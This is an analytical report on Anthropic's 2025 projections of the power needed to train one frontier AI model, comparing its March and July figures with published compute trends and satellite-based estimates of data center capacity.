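# Anthropic's 2025 projection that training one frontier AI model would take 5 gigawatts by 2027

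## What Anthropic told the White House, and how it changed the figures

On 6 March, Anthropic (2025), the US company that develops the Claude models, told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy that training a single frontier AI model would require computing clusters drawing about 5 gigawatts (GW) of power by 2027. That is roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and a cluster is a set of AI chips networked to work on one computation. Anthropic also urged the government to aim for 50 additional GW of power for AI by 2027. That July, Anthropic's policy paper *Build AI in America* (2025) projected that one training run would need 2 GW in 2027 and 5 GW in 2028.

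Anthropic's March letter responded to the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), which the agency published on the White House office's behalf on 6 February. President Trump had ordered the plan in January, and anyone could propose what should go into it. The suggested topics included data centers and energy consumption. Responses were due by 15 March, could be at most 15 pages long, and had to declare that they contained no business-proprietary or confidential information. Anthropic also had to cover export controls, security testing, lab security and government purchasing of AI, and gave energy about a page. Under these limits, the letter was unlikely to include the calculation behind the 5 GW figure.

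### Power, energy and what a data center uses

Anthropic's 5 GW figure is the power that a training run, the continuous computation that produces one model, would draw. A utility could use it to work out how much generation and transmission the run would need at any one moment. The total electricity consumed would also depend on how long the run lasted, and Anthropic gave no duration. A run that drew 5 GW without a break for 90 days, for example, would use 10.8 terawatt-hours (5 GW × 24 hours × 90 days = 10,800 gigawatt-hours).

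Engineers also distinguish a site's capacity, the most power it can use, from its draw, the power it is using at a given moment. A site here means one data center campus, with its buildings close together under one owner or operator. Draw falls below capacity whenever chips fail, wait for data or sit idle between jobs, so a site with 5 GW of capacity may draw less than that much of the time.

A data center's power figure can also refer to either IT power or facility power. IT power is the capacity needed for the computing hardware alone. Facility power covers the whole site, including cooling and electrical losses, and is usually 1.2 to 1.5 times the IT power. At that ratio, 5 GW of facility power leaves 3.3 to 4.2 GW for the computers, while 5 GW of IT power requires 6 to 7.5 GW for the whole site.

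Finally, the 5 GW figure covers only the training of one model. AI companies also use electricity for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests or do tasks. Each task takes little power, but the total grows as more people use the model. As Anthropic explained in July, developers train their largest models mostly inside single data centers, where they can link the chips closely, so they need a great deal of electricity in a few places. They can spread inference over many smaller data centers, preferably near users to shorten the wait for an answer.

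### The energy passage of March 2025

Anthropic told the White House that training a single frontier model by 2027 would require "networked computing clusters drawing approximately five gigawatts of power." It scaled that figure up to cover "all leading AI developers" and concluded that the United States would have to deploy "tens of additional gigawatts" within three years, or by early 2028. Inference would require additional "substantial power," which Anthropic did not quantify. Based on these estimates, it proposed that the government consider a national target of 50 additional GW dedicated to the AI industry by 2027, and made a list of requests on permits, power lines and federal land.

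Anthropic did not say how many developers it had in mind. Four or five at 5 GW each would need 20 to 25 GW for training, leaving 25 to 30 GW of the target for inference. The dates match less well, because the need is spread over three years and the target is due sooner.

The company wrote that training "will require" this much power, which is hard to test because no fixed amount of electricity makes a model a frontier model. The best-equipped developers set the frontier, so if none of them can get more than 1 GW for a training run, then a frontier model takes 1 GW. A power shortage could therefore never show that frontier models required 5 GW but developers couldn't get it. The only checkable claim is that a leading developer will use about 5 GW to train one model.

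Anthropic did not show how it had arrived at the number. It gave no estimate of the computation involved, no assumption about the efficiency of future chips and no outside source. The only footnote in the energy passage supports a different claim, that authoritarian governments were courting American AI companies with cheap energy. The figure may still have been well informed, since Anthropic trains frontier models and presumably knew what it hoped to build two years ahead, which few outsiders did. But Anthropic was also a prospective buyer of the electricity and was asking the government to make it easier to get, so a large number helped its case.

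In the same letter, Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI" to emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027." It meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use any digital interface available to a human worker, reason through tasks for hours, days or even weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections. A web summary of the submission narrowed the window slightly, to late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic never wrote that powerful AI would need a 5 GW training run, but it gave the same officials nearly the same date for both, and the urgency of its energy request depends on that timing.

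Anthropic also told those officials that if the power did not arrive, US developers might have to move operations abroad or postpone important research. It said moving abroad could expose model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) to theft and leave valuable systems open to disruption or coercion by foreign powers.

The 50 GW target got most of the attention. Anthropic's web summary mentions it but omits the 5 GW projection for a single model, which readers could find only in the submission itself. *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* (Jones, 2025), a Semafor report published the same day, also mentions the 50 GW target and omits the 5 GW projection. It describes Anthropic as among the first tech companies to publish a proposal.

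### The July 2025 revision

Four months later, Anthropic published *Build AI in America*, a paper of about 30 pages on how the executive branch could speed up construction of data centers, power plants and transmission lines. In the chapter on energy demand, Anthropic wrote that, if the United States "unlocks its energy sector's potential," it expected to use a 2 GW data center for a single training run in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. It added that leading developers and other experts expected the 5 GW data center between 2028 and 2030, which was consistent with its own projections.

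This time Anthropic showed how it calculated the total. It projected that a "handful" of US companies competing at the frontier would together need 20 to 25 GW for training by 2028, split across several locations. Many people expected inference to use about as much power as training, or more. Anthropic concluded that the whole US AI sector would need at least 50 GW by 2028.

| Statement | Figure | Year | Wording | Condition |
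|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, one model | About 5 GW | By 2027 | Training "will require" clusters "drawing" this power | None |
| July 2025, one training run | 2 GW | 2027 | "we anticipate using" a data center of this size | The US "unlocks its energy sector's potential" |
| July 2025, one training run | 5 GW | 2028 | The same | The same |
| March 2025, US AI industry | 50 additional GW | By 2027 | A target the government "should consider" | None |
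| July 2025, US AI sector | At least 50 GW | By 2028 | "on track to require" | For the US to keep its lead in AI |

Anthropic cut its 2027 projection for a single training run by 60 percent, from 5 GW to 2 GW, and moved the 5 GW run to 2028. It also moved the 50 GW figure a year later, and used it for the total capacity the sector must have rather than the power to be added.

Anthropic attached no condition to its March figure. In July it said it would use 2 GW in 2027 if the energy supply opened up, which makes the reduction larger than it looks. In the same paper, it judged that the United States was "not on track" to meet AI's needs by 2028. It estimated that building a gigawatt-scale data center could take up to two years, so developers would have to clear the permits by 2026 for a site to operate by 2028. The 2 GW is best read as a figure for favorable circumstances. Anthropic was not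 entirely consistent about the condition, which it left out of the executive summary when it said it expected frontier training "to require data centers with 5-gigawatt capacity in 2028."

Anthropic appears not to have explained the change publicly, and its July chapter on energy demand does not mention the March figure. A change in what the company was measuring would not account for the difference. The wording moved from clusters "drawing" power to data centers with "capacity," but a site cannot draw more than its capacity, so 5 GW of draw implies at least 5 GW of capacity and the gap is no smaller. If the March figure meant IT power and the July figure meant facility power, the gap would widen, because a 2 GW facility has only 1.3 to 1.7 GW for its computers, about a third of the March figure or less.

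A difference in timing could better reconcile the two statements. If "by 2027" meant the last weeks of that year, and the July paper's 5 GW data center opened in the first weeks of 2028, they would be only a month or two apart. Anthropic's appendix of notional targets has developers finishing their frontier training data centers by early 2028. But a developer cannot use both 2 GW and 5 GW for the same run in 2027, so the two projections cannot both be right for most of that year.

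More likely, the company had shifted from projecting what a developer would want to projecting what it could get. "Will require" expresses a need, while "we anticipate using," which follows a condition about supply, is closer to a plan. This is an inference from the wording, and the company may equally have revised its view of how quickly training runs would grow.

Anthropic's language later became even less specific. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic vows to protect consumers from rising electricity costs* reported on 11 February 2026 that the company had promised to cover the increases in consumers' electricity prices that its data centers cause. In that pledge, Anthropic wrote that training one frontier model "will soon require gigawatts of power," and that the US AI sector would need at least 50 GW "over the next several years." The statement about a single model gives no year or exact figure,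 so it is compatible with both of the earlier projections and very unlikely to turn out wrong.

### What would count as 5 GW in 2027

Whether the March projection comes true depends partly on how one reads it, and Anthropic left several choices open.

The projection's "by 2027" can mean before the year begins or before it ends, and in early December 2026 the stricter deadline is less than four weeks away. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay of 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January (Amodei, 2026). If the delay does not grow, that run will start in 2027 instead of 2026.

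The March and July descriptions also differ on location. The "networked computing clusters" of March could be at several sites, joined by fast connections so that they work on one model. In July, Anthropic wrote of a data center for each run. Three linked sites of 1.7 GW each would fit the March description but not the July one, and they might be much easier to supply with power. Anthropic pointed out how hard it would be to build 5 GW of generation next to one data center by 2028, when even the largest US nuclear plants reach only about 4 to 4.5 GW.

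Neither document says whether Anthropic meant IT power or facility power. Anthropic knew the difference, because it noted in July that one of the outside forecasts it cited left out cooling. "Computing clusters drawing" power sounds more like the hardware alone, and a data center's "capacity" sounds more like the whole site, but neither phrase is conclusive. A campus with 5 GW of facility power might have 3.8 GW of IT power, so it would reach the projected 5 GW only if Anthropic meant facility power.

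Capacity and draw can differ in the same way. A developer might finish 5 GW of capacity in 2027 and train its model on part of it, using the rest for inference or experiments. A company's total capacity is therefore a poor guide to the power any single run draws. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post that draws on reporting by The Information, put Anthropic's data center capacity at 1.4 GW in 2025, 5 GW in 2026 and 9.5 GW in 2027. The 2026 figure matches the 5 GW that Anthropic projected for a single training run in 2027, but it covers everything the company does with its chips, including serving customers.

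On the most lenient reading, a developer meets the projection if on 31 December 2027 it is training one model across several linked sites whose facility capacity adds up to 5 GW, which could mean as little as 3.3 GW of IT power. On the strictest reading, a training run must be drawing 5 GW for its computing hardware at a single site at the start of 2027, and that site would need 6 to 7.5 GW in total. Anthropic's March wording settles two of the differences between these readings, since "networked" clusters may be at several sites and "drawing" refers to actual use. It doesn't specify whether the deadline is the start or the end of 2027, or whether the 5 GW includes cooling.

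## The forecasts and trends behind the 5 GW figure

In July 2025, Anthropic cited two outside texts for a 5 GW data center that trains one model, and added its own projections without showing how it calculated them. One text relied partly on a plan that Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly discussing in early 2024, and the other may also have taken the number from OpenAI. Neither text dates a 5 GW training run to 2027. Researchers who measure how fast training runs have grown use a different method and reach similar dates. They project about 1 to 2 GW by the end of 2027, and 5 GW most likely in late 2028 or 2029.

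### Where the number came from

To show what leading developers expected, Anthropic cited *Powering AI data centers*, a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper dated 9 October 2024. Its one relevant sentence states that leading AI companies anticipate data centers needing as much as 5 GW. The briefing doesn't name the companies, give a year or connect the figure with training a single model, so the dates in Anthropic's paper, 2028 to 2030, must have come from another source.

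They match the other text, an essay by Tim Fist and Arnab Datta published the same month by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. Fist and Datta argued that staying at the forefront of AI would probably require being able to build 5 GW clusters within five years. They cited a March 2024 report in The Information that Microsoft and OpenAI planned a supercomputer for as soon as 2028 that could need 5 GW. They also extrapolated the computation used to train the largest models, which had been growing about fivefold a year, and found that developers would need clusters of roughly this size by 2030. They expected such a cluster to span several sites.

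*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the research group Epoch AI and the energy research nonprofit EPRI, includes the Microsoft–OpenAI site in a list of large planned data centers but marks the project as tentative and possibly canceled. The list shows the site opening in 2028 and reaching 5 GW only in 2030.

OpenAI used the number again in September 2024, when it gave US officials a document about building 5 GW data centers in various states, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pitched White House on Unprecedented Data Center Buildout* (2024). In that document, *Infrastructure is Destiny* (2024), OpenAI wrote that it had estimated the size from "computational demand trends for frontier AI models," but gave no calculation. It described each campus as having two million AI chips and $100 billion of investment. A source at OpenAI told Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, that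 5 GW was "illustrative" of the scale needed and not definitive. DLA Piper's briefing came out two weeks after the Bloomberg report and discusses a White House meeting with AI companies that September, so the "leading AI companies" it mentions may largely mean OpenAI.

The Biden administration was using the same figure by January 2025. Fortune (2025) quoted Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, who expected leading developers to seek data centers with "as much as five gigawatts of capacity for training AI models" by around 2028. The White House's *AI Assessment* (2025), published that month, compares several outside forecasts of data centers' electricity use and adds that leading developers' internal forecasts were higher. Officials had evidently seen or heard of such internal forecasts. OpenAI had given them its 5 GW document four months earlier, though other developers may have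 told them something similar.

A law firm, a think tank and a White House adviser all gave 5 GW, but they may have been repeating what one or two developers hoped to build, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Developers' plans do matter, since developers decide how large a training run will be. But those plans were for 2028 at the earliest, and Anthropic's March projection was for 2027.

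### How much computation 5 GW provides

Anyone can check a power figure against the size of the model it would train. A watt is one joule per second, so:

power in watts = total FLOP ÷ (run length in seconds × FLOP per joule)

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip. "FLOP per joule" here means the useful operations the cluster completes for each joule its site can supply, so it already accounts for cooling and for chips that are idle while waiting for data.

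A 100-day training run at 5 GW would use 4.3×10^16 joules, or 12 terawatt-hours. At an illustrative efficiency of 3×10^11 FLOP per joule, that is enough for about 1.3×10^28 FLOP. EPRI puts the training compute of Grok 3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, at roughly 4×10^26 FLOP, so the 5 GW run would be about 32 times as large.

The efficiency is a reasonable guess for the chips of that time. xAI trained Grok 3 in a Memphis data center with a capacity of about 150 MW, perhaps for 120 days, which works out to 2.6×10^11 FLOP per joule. The same calculation for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, gives less than half that efficiency.

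| Training run | Total FLOP | Length | Power | FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2×10^25 | About 95 days | 22 MW | 1.1×10^11 |
| Grok 3 | 4×10^26 | About 120 days | 150 MW | 2.6×10^11 |
| 5 GW, illustrative efficiency | 1.3×10^28 | 100 days | 5 GW | 3×10^11 |
| 5 GW, with a 62% gain from newer chips | 2.1×10^28 | 100 days | 5 GW | 4.9×10^11 |
| 5 GW, with the same gain and 8-bit arithmetic | 4.2×10^28 | 100 days | 5 GW | 9.7×10^11 |

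The estimates for individual runs are rough. IFP, for example, put GPT-4 at around 30 MW and not 22.

The last two rows show how much the chips matter. The B200 chip, which Nvidia began delivering in late 2024, performs about 62 percent more operations per joule than the H100 chips that trained Grok 3. Training with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but quicker to process than 16-bit ones, doubles efficiency on paper, though EPRI doubts that developers will get the full doubling in practice. With both gains, the run of 1.3×10^28 FLOP would need only about 1.5 GW, and a developer with 5 GW could instead train a model with roughly 100 times as much computation as Grok 3.

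### What the published trends project

Epoch AI and EPRI based their forecast on the same relation, applied to growth rates. If the computation used in the largest training runs quadruples every year, power has to quadruple too, unless the runs get longer or the chips get more efficient. Epoch AI therefore calculated the growth in power by dividing the growth in computation by the growth in both run length and efficiency.

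- Training computation had grown 4.2 times a year since 2018, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3.6 to 4.9. Epoch AI assumed this would continue.
- Efficiency would improve by 33 to 52 percent a year. The lower number averages two historical estimates for AI chips, and the higher one adds a single doubling over five years from 8-bit training.
- Runs would get 10 to 20 percent longer each year. They had been lengthening by 26 to 50 percent, but many already lasted about 100 days, and developers are under pressure to release models quickly.

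The middle values of these ranges give a growth rate of 4.2 ÷ (1.42 × 1.15), or about 2.6 times a year. Epoch AI drew many random combinations from the ranges, and 80 percent of the results fell between 2.2 and 2.9. Power had grown at the lower of those rates, 2.2 times a year, since 2018. In August 2025 the largest runs took about 100 to 150 MW each, and the forecast was for 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. These figures are for facility power capacity rather than average draw.

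I̶t is worth knowing why the forecast runs above the historical rate.

Epoch AI expected the length of training runs to grow more slowly, and assumed that developers would then add chips to keep computation on trend. Developers might instead accept slower growth in computation, as the white paper acknowledges, and power demand would then grow more slowly too. Epoch AI also did not model whether utilities and power plants could supply this much electricity.

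*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses data on 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025, and fits trends to those that ranked in the world's top ten when they started. The power these leading systems needed roughly doubled every year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 2.2 times. The top system in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which had expanded to 300 MW by then. If the trend holds, the top system will need 9 GW in June 2030. Doubling yearly from 300 MW gives about 2 GW at the end of 2027 and 5 GW in 2029.

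There are two reasons not to read this as a forecast of training runs. Pilz and colleagues counted only systems on one campus, so they would miss a cluster that links several sites, as Anthropic described in March. The largest company-owned systems also had about ten times the computing performance that the largest training runs needed, so a 5 GW supercomputer does not imply a 5 GW training run.

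The studies are not fully independent of one another. Epoch AI's staff worked on the supercomputer study with researchers from two other groups, and IFP took its growth rate for computation from Epoch AI. An error in Epoch AI's data on models and chips would affect all of these studies.

### The March figure against the trend

If the largest training run drew 150 MW in mid-2025, growth of 2.2 to 2.9 times a year would bring that to 0.5 to 0.7 GW at the end of 2026 and 1.1 to 2.2 GW at the end of 2027. To reach 5 GW, power would have to grow about 4.1 times a year if "by 2027" means the end of that year, or tenfold a year if it means the start.

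The starting point makes some difference, and it is uncertain because nobody outside xAI knows exactly how much of Colossus the company used for Grok 4, its mid-2025 model.

| Starting point | Power at the end of 2027 | Yearly growth needed for 5 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 80 MW at the start of 2025 (Epoch AI's fitted trend) | 0.9–2.0 GW | 4.0 times |
| 150 MW in mid-2025 | 1.1–2.2 GW | 4.1 times |
| 150 MW at the start of 2025 (when xAI finished pretraining Grok 3) | 1.6–3.7 GW | 3.2 times |
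| 300 MW in mid-2025 (if Grok 4 used all of Colossus) | 2.2–4.3 GW | 3.1 times |

Even from the highest of these starting points, the largest run would fall short of 5 GW, though only slightly at the fastest growth rate. EPRI came to a similar conclusion when it listed Anthropic's March figure among planned clusters and noted that it "would be much faster than the historical trend."

Power growth of about four times a year is almost as fast as the growth in computation, which is 4.2 times a year. Power would rise that quickly if chips stopped improving and runs stopped getting longer, which is unlikely. If chips keep improving and runs keep getting longer as Epoch AI expects, computation would have to grow about 6 to 7.4 times a year for power to grow fourfold.

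Anthropic wrote of clusters "drawing" 5 GW, which is harder to reach than 5 GW of capacity. EPRI cites an estimate that AI servers use about 70 percent of their rated capacity on average, so a training run that drew 5 GW might need about 7 GW of capacity.

The July figures fit much better. A 2 GW run in 2027 is near the top of the range projected from 150 MW in mid-2025, and going from 2 GW to 5 GW in a year is 2.5-fold growth, close to Epoch AI's middle estimate. On the same projection, the largest run would pass 5 GW between autumn 2028 and the end of 2029.

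### What could make power grow faster or slower

Spending is one reason power use might grow faster than the trend. EPRI cites a Bloomberg figure that the largest cloud companies would invest up to $371 billion in AI data centers in 2025, 44 percent more than in 2024, and calculates that this could pay for about 10 GW. At that rate, a 5 GW cluster would cost around $185 billion, half of those companies' combined investment for the year. Even OpenAI's estimate of $100 billion would be a lot to commit to a cluster for one model, compared with the roughly $7 billion that xAI's Colossus cost.

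A developer can also use more power to finish training sooner. A 150-day run at 2 GW would take 60 days at 5 GW. Companies that release new models every few months may find the extra chips worthwhile, especially since the chips can be used for other work afterwards.

Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, to train models that reason through problems step by step. These models improve with more of this training. EPRI cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that companies were scaling it up rapidly and might need millions of chips. A B200 chip and its supporting equipment draw close to 2 kW, so 2.5 million of them would need 5 GW. Anthropic may have reached its March figure by similar reasoning, but it does not confirm this in its letter.

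More efficient training reduces the power needed for a given model, but developers have so far tended to respond by training larger models instead of saving the electricity. In early 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek drew attention for training models with about a tenth of the computation that comparable US models had used. EPRI estimates that training one of them, DeepSeek-V3, took around 3 MW of power. The large US cloud companies still announced substantial increases in AI investment for that year.

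Longer training runs would do more to limit power demand. If run lengths kept growing at their historical 26 to 50 percent a year, and efficiency improved at Epoch AI's middle rate, power would grow by a factor of only 2.0 to 2.3 a year. But hardware and methods keep improving, so rather than train for more than about 14 or 15 months, a developer would do better to start later with better chips.

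The other demands on a company's chips may matter most. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that AI's power use was split roughly equally between training, experiments and inference. A company with that split would need 15 GW in total to train one model with 5 GW, and it could not train any other model at the same time. The newsletter estimate of Anthropic's capacity in 2027 was 9.5 GW. An equal split would leave about 3.2 GW of that for training. A 5 GW run would take more than half of the total while the company also had customers to serve.

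## What satellite images and permits show about the clusters built

In late November 2026, the largest AI data center was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 1.2 GW of IT power, or 1.7 GW with cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI, which tracks such sites through satellite images and permits, has found none due to reach 5 GW by the end of 2027. A developer could still reach 5 GW by training one model across many sites. To do so, Anthropic would need about three quarters of Colossus 2, which it shares with other companies, and all seven other sites where Epoch AI lists it as a user.

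### How Epoch AI estimates a site's power

Companies rarely publish how much power a data center uses, but they can't easily hide the cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and at most modern AI sites the fans that remove it stand on the roofs or beside the buildings. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers count the cooling units and their fans, and estimate each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of products. Then they calculate:

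IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of facility power to IT power. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for other owners, unless it has better information.

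At Google's site in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit gives the towers' water flow, which converts to about 212 MW.

When the researchers know which chips a site has, they multiply the number of chips by the server power needed per chip, then add 14 percent for other computing equipment. This method is more reliable, and they could use it for Colossus 2 because SpaceX, which now owns the data centers that xAI built, disclosed enough information in a securities filing. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) reports that the first cluster there had about 110,000 Nvidia processors and 210 MW of server power, or 239 MW of IT power once the other equipment is included. By June 2026 the site had at least 830 MW of server power, or 946 MW of IT power.

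About 80 percent of the time, an estimate of IT power falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The true value for Colossus 2, most recently estimated at 1,246 MW, could therefore easily be anywhere from 890 to 1,740 MW. Larger errors also happen. The researchers first put Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin at 1.5 GW, too much for a building of its size, because they mistook its air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

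The dates are also estimates. Epoch AI normally assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after builders finish its roof, or later if it still lacks cooling or power. This matters most for the Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic, where the buildings have no external cooling equipment to count. According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026), the site grew from 910 to 1,037 MW in October 2026, but that date comes from a rule of thumb. The page's latest satellite image is from June, when the generators and cooling for the two new buildings were still unfinished.

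### The record for a single site

| Date | Largest site | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion, Nebraska | 237 MW |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1, Memphis | 278 MW |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle, Indiana | 398 MW |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 626 MW |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 910 MW |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2, Memphis | 946 MW |
| October 2026 | New Carlisle | 1,037 MW |
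| Late November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW |

The lead changed again in November. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a chart updated on 6 November, still ranked New Carlisle first and still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW. Epoch AI has since raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW. The order of the two sites is uncertain because the possible errors are large.

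In September, Epoch AI fitted a trend to the first six of these records. It found that the largest site's power had grown by a factor of 2.3 a year, doubling every ten months (90 percent confidence interval: 8 to 13 months). Six records are a small sample, and in two of them New Carlisle broke its own record. But the trend has held up reasonably well since. It implied about 1,380 MW for late November, and Colossus 2 was 10 percent below that.

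### When one site could reach 5 GW

At Epoch AI's ratios, 5 GW of facility power corresponds to 3.6 to 4.2 GW of IT power. If the record keeps doubling every ten months from 1,246 MW, a single site will reach that range between about March and May 2028. With the fastest doubling time in the interval, eight months, a site could just reach it in late 2027. If Anthropic meant 5 GW of IT power, a site would reach that level in late July 2028 on the ten-month trend.

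Developers plan to add power more slowly than the trend. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach 1,531 MW in February 2027 and no site to set a new record until 2028, when Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana should pass 1,600 MW. New Carlisle should follow with 1,925 MW in March of that year and Fairwater Wisconsin with 2,263 MW in May. Even Fairwater would have only about 2.7 GW of facility power. The sites due in 2028 would have roughly half the power that the trend predicts, and a line fitted to the planned sites grows by a factor of only 1.5 a year.

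Epoch AI calls this weak evidence of a slowdown, since there are few sites and their schedules may change. But it is fairly strong evidence that no site will have 5 GW by the end of 2027. Colossus 2 grew unusually fast, and 13 months after xAI began clearing the land, the site had 490 MW. A developer who broke ground in December 2026 would need about seven times as much in the same 13 months. The other possibility is that Epoch AI has missed a campus that is already under construction and far larger than any on the list.

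SpaceX has proposed a bigger campus, of up to 6 GW, in Cochise County, Arizona, which Elon Musk named Colossus 3 on 27 November. According to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026), the county's planning commission will vote on it on 9 December, and the state's attorney general has asked for a delay. Local media put the cost at $50 billion. On Epoch AI's cost estimates, that would roughly pay for the land, buildings and utilities, and the servers and networking would cost more than another $100 billion. The campus has almost no chance of reaching 5 GW in 2027, even if the commission approves it this month.

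Anthropic's July projection, a 2 GW data center for one training run in 2027, is much closer to what is being built. Colossus 2's planned 1,531 MW comes to about 2.1 GW of facility power, although Epoch AI thinks the site may need mobile coolers to support that much. SpaceX owns the site, and Anthropic is only one of its users. New Carlisle, the largest site that Anthropic appears to have to itself, should stay at about 1.2 GW of facility power through 2027 and reach 2.3 GW in March 2028. If Anthropic meant 2 GW of IT power, no tracked site reaches that before May 2028.

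### Anthropic's sites added together

In March, Anthropic wrote of "networked" clusters, which may span several sites. Epoch AI lists the company as a user of eight sites, including one due to open at the end of December, but is unsure about some of them. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* (2026) and *Amazon Ridgeland* (2026) describe Anthropic's use of those two Mississippi sites as speculative, and its *Anthropic Lake Mariner* (2026) describes the company's use of that site as likely.

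| Site | IT power, early December 2026 | IT power, end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | 1,037 MW |
| Madison, Mississippi | 284 MW | 284 MW |
| Ridgeland, Mississippi | 228 MW | 284 MW |
| Berwick, Pennsylvania | 108 MW | 169 MW |
| Colossus 1, Memphis | 340 MW | 340 MW |
| Lake Mariner, New York | 210 MW | 378 MW |
| Barber Lake, Texas | Not yet open | 207 MW |
| **Total without Colossus 2** | **2.2 GW** | **2.7 GW** |
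| Colossus 2, Memphis (shared) | 1,246 MW | 1,531 MW |
| **Total with all of Colossus 2** | **3.5 GW** | **4.2 GW** |

With a ratio of 1.2 for Amazon's sites and 1.4 for the others, the seven sites other than Colossus 2 will have about 3.4 GW of facility power at the end of 2027, and all eight together will have 5.6 GW. To use 5 GW for one training run, Anthropic would need all the power at the seven sites and 1.6 of the 2.1 GW at Colossus 2.

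Anthropic may not keep its access to Colossus 2. Either side can end Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, and *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that Anthropic could lose the capacity under one agreement by early April 2027 and under the other by the end of May.

But Anthropic certainly has capacity that is missing from the table. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent, and it often can't tell who rents a site. It attributes no site owned by Google or Microsoft to Anthropic, yet Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic has committed to pay at least $121.3 billion to Google and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. The newsletter estimate that Anthropic will use 9.5 GW in total in 2027 would also imply a lot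 of untracked capacity.

Two of Anthropic's supply deals are measured in gigawatts. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had secured up to 5 GW from Amazon, with nearly 1 GW coming online by the end of the year. The satellite record roughly matches that schedule, with the Amazon sites in the table gaining about 0.8 GW of facility power during 2026. Under the other deal, Broadcom will supply about 3.5 GW of Google's TPU chips between 2027 and 2031, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*. The two deals total up to about 8.5 GW, but their sizes don't show how much will be running in 2027.

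Anthropic's securities filing is less useful because it gives the company's commitments in dollars. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reported that these came to between $542 billion and $567 billion in October. *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a larger total of $900.9 billion from the November amendment. That total covers all purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing.

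There is no reliable price for converting these sums to gigawatts. Anthropic's deal with Amazon, more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 GW, works out to about $2 billion per gigawatt per year. But Epoch AI estimates that building a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, or $7.6 billion a year over five years.

### Training one model at several sites

Separate sites count toward one training run only if they can work on the same model. Developers usually run many copies of the model and give each copy different data. After every step, the chips average the changes calculated from each copy's data, which keeps the copies identical. Chips that hold parts of the same copy exchange results constantly, so they have to be close together. The copies need to exchange data only once per step, so a developer can put them in different cities.

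Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and the update to each one takes two bytes. Every site then has to send 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits, per step. A connection of 16 terabits per second would take one second, which is tolerable if a step takes ten seconds. The sites can also reduce the delay by sending data while they are still computing. Distance matters little, since light travels 1,000 km through optical fiber in about 5 milliseconds. The harder problems are getting enough fiber and keeping the sites synchronized, because a fault at one can delay all the others. Adding more copies of the model also increases the data processed per step, and beyond some point the extra data improves the model very little.

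Developers have already trained frontier models across several data centers. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra this way, and OpenAI said the same of GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Neither company disclosed how much power it used. In November 2025, Microsoft announced a dedicated network between its Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin so that they could work on the same job. Epoch AI projects that the two sites will together have about 1.6 GW of facility power in early 2027.

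Google DeepMind has also developed DiLoCo, a method that needs far less communication because each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. In a 2025 version, the sites exchange these results piece by piece while training continues, which cuts the bandwidth they need about a hundredfold. The researchers tested it on models with billions of parameters, much smaller than frontier models, so it may not work as well at 5 GW.

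Anthropic has a further difficulty because its sites use different chips. The Amazon sites use Amazon's Trainium chips, the two Colossus sites use Nvidia's, and Lake Mariner uses Google's TPUs. These chips differ in speed and need different software, which makes them hard to synchronize. Anthropic has a system that spreads its work over all of them, but as Forlini describes it, the system chooses which chips run each workload, which is easier than combining different chips for a single workload. A training run is more likely to use one type of chip. At the end of 2027, Anthropic could have about 2.1 GW of facility power at the four Amazon sites, or 2.6 GW at the two Colossus sites in Memphis if it had both to itself.

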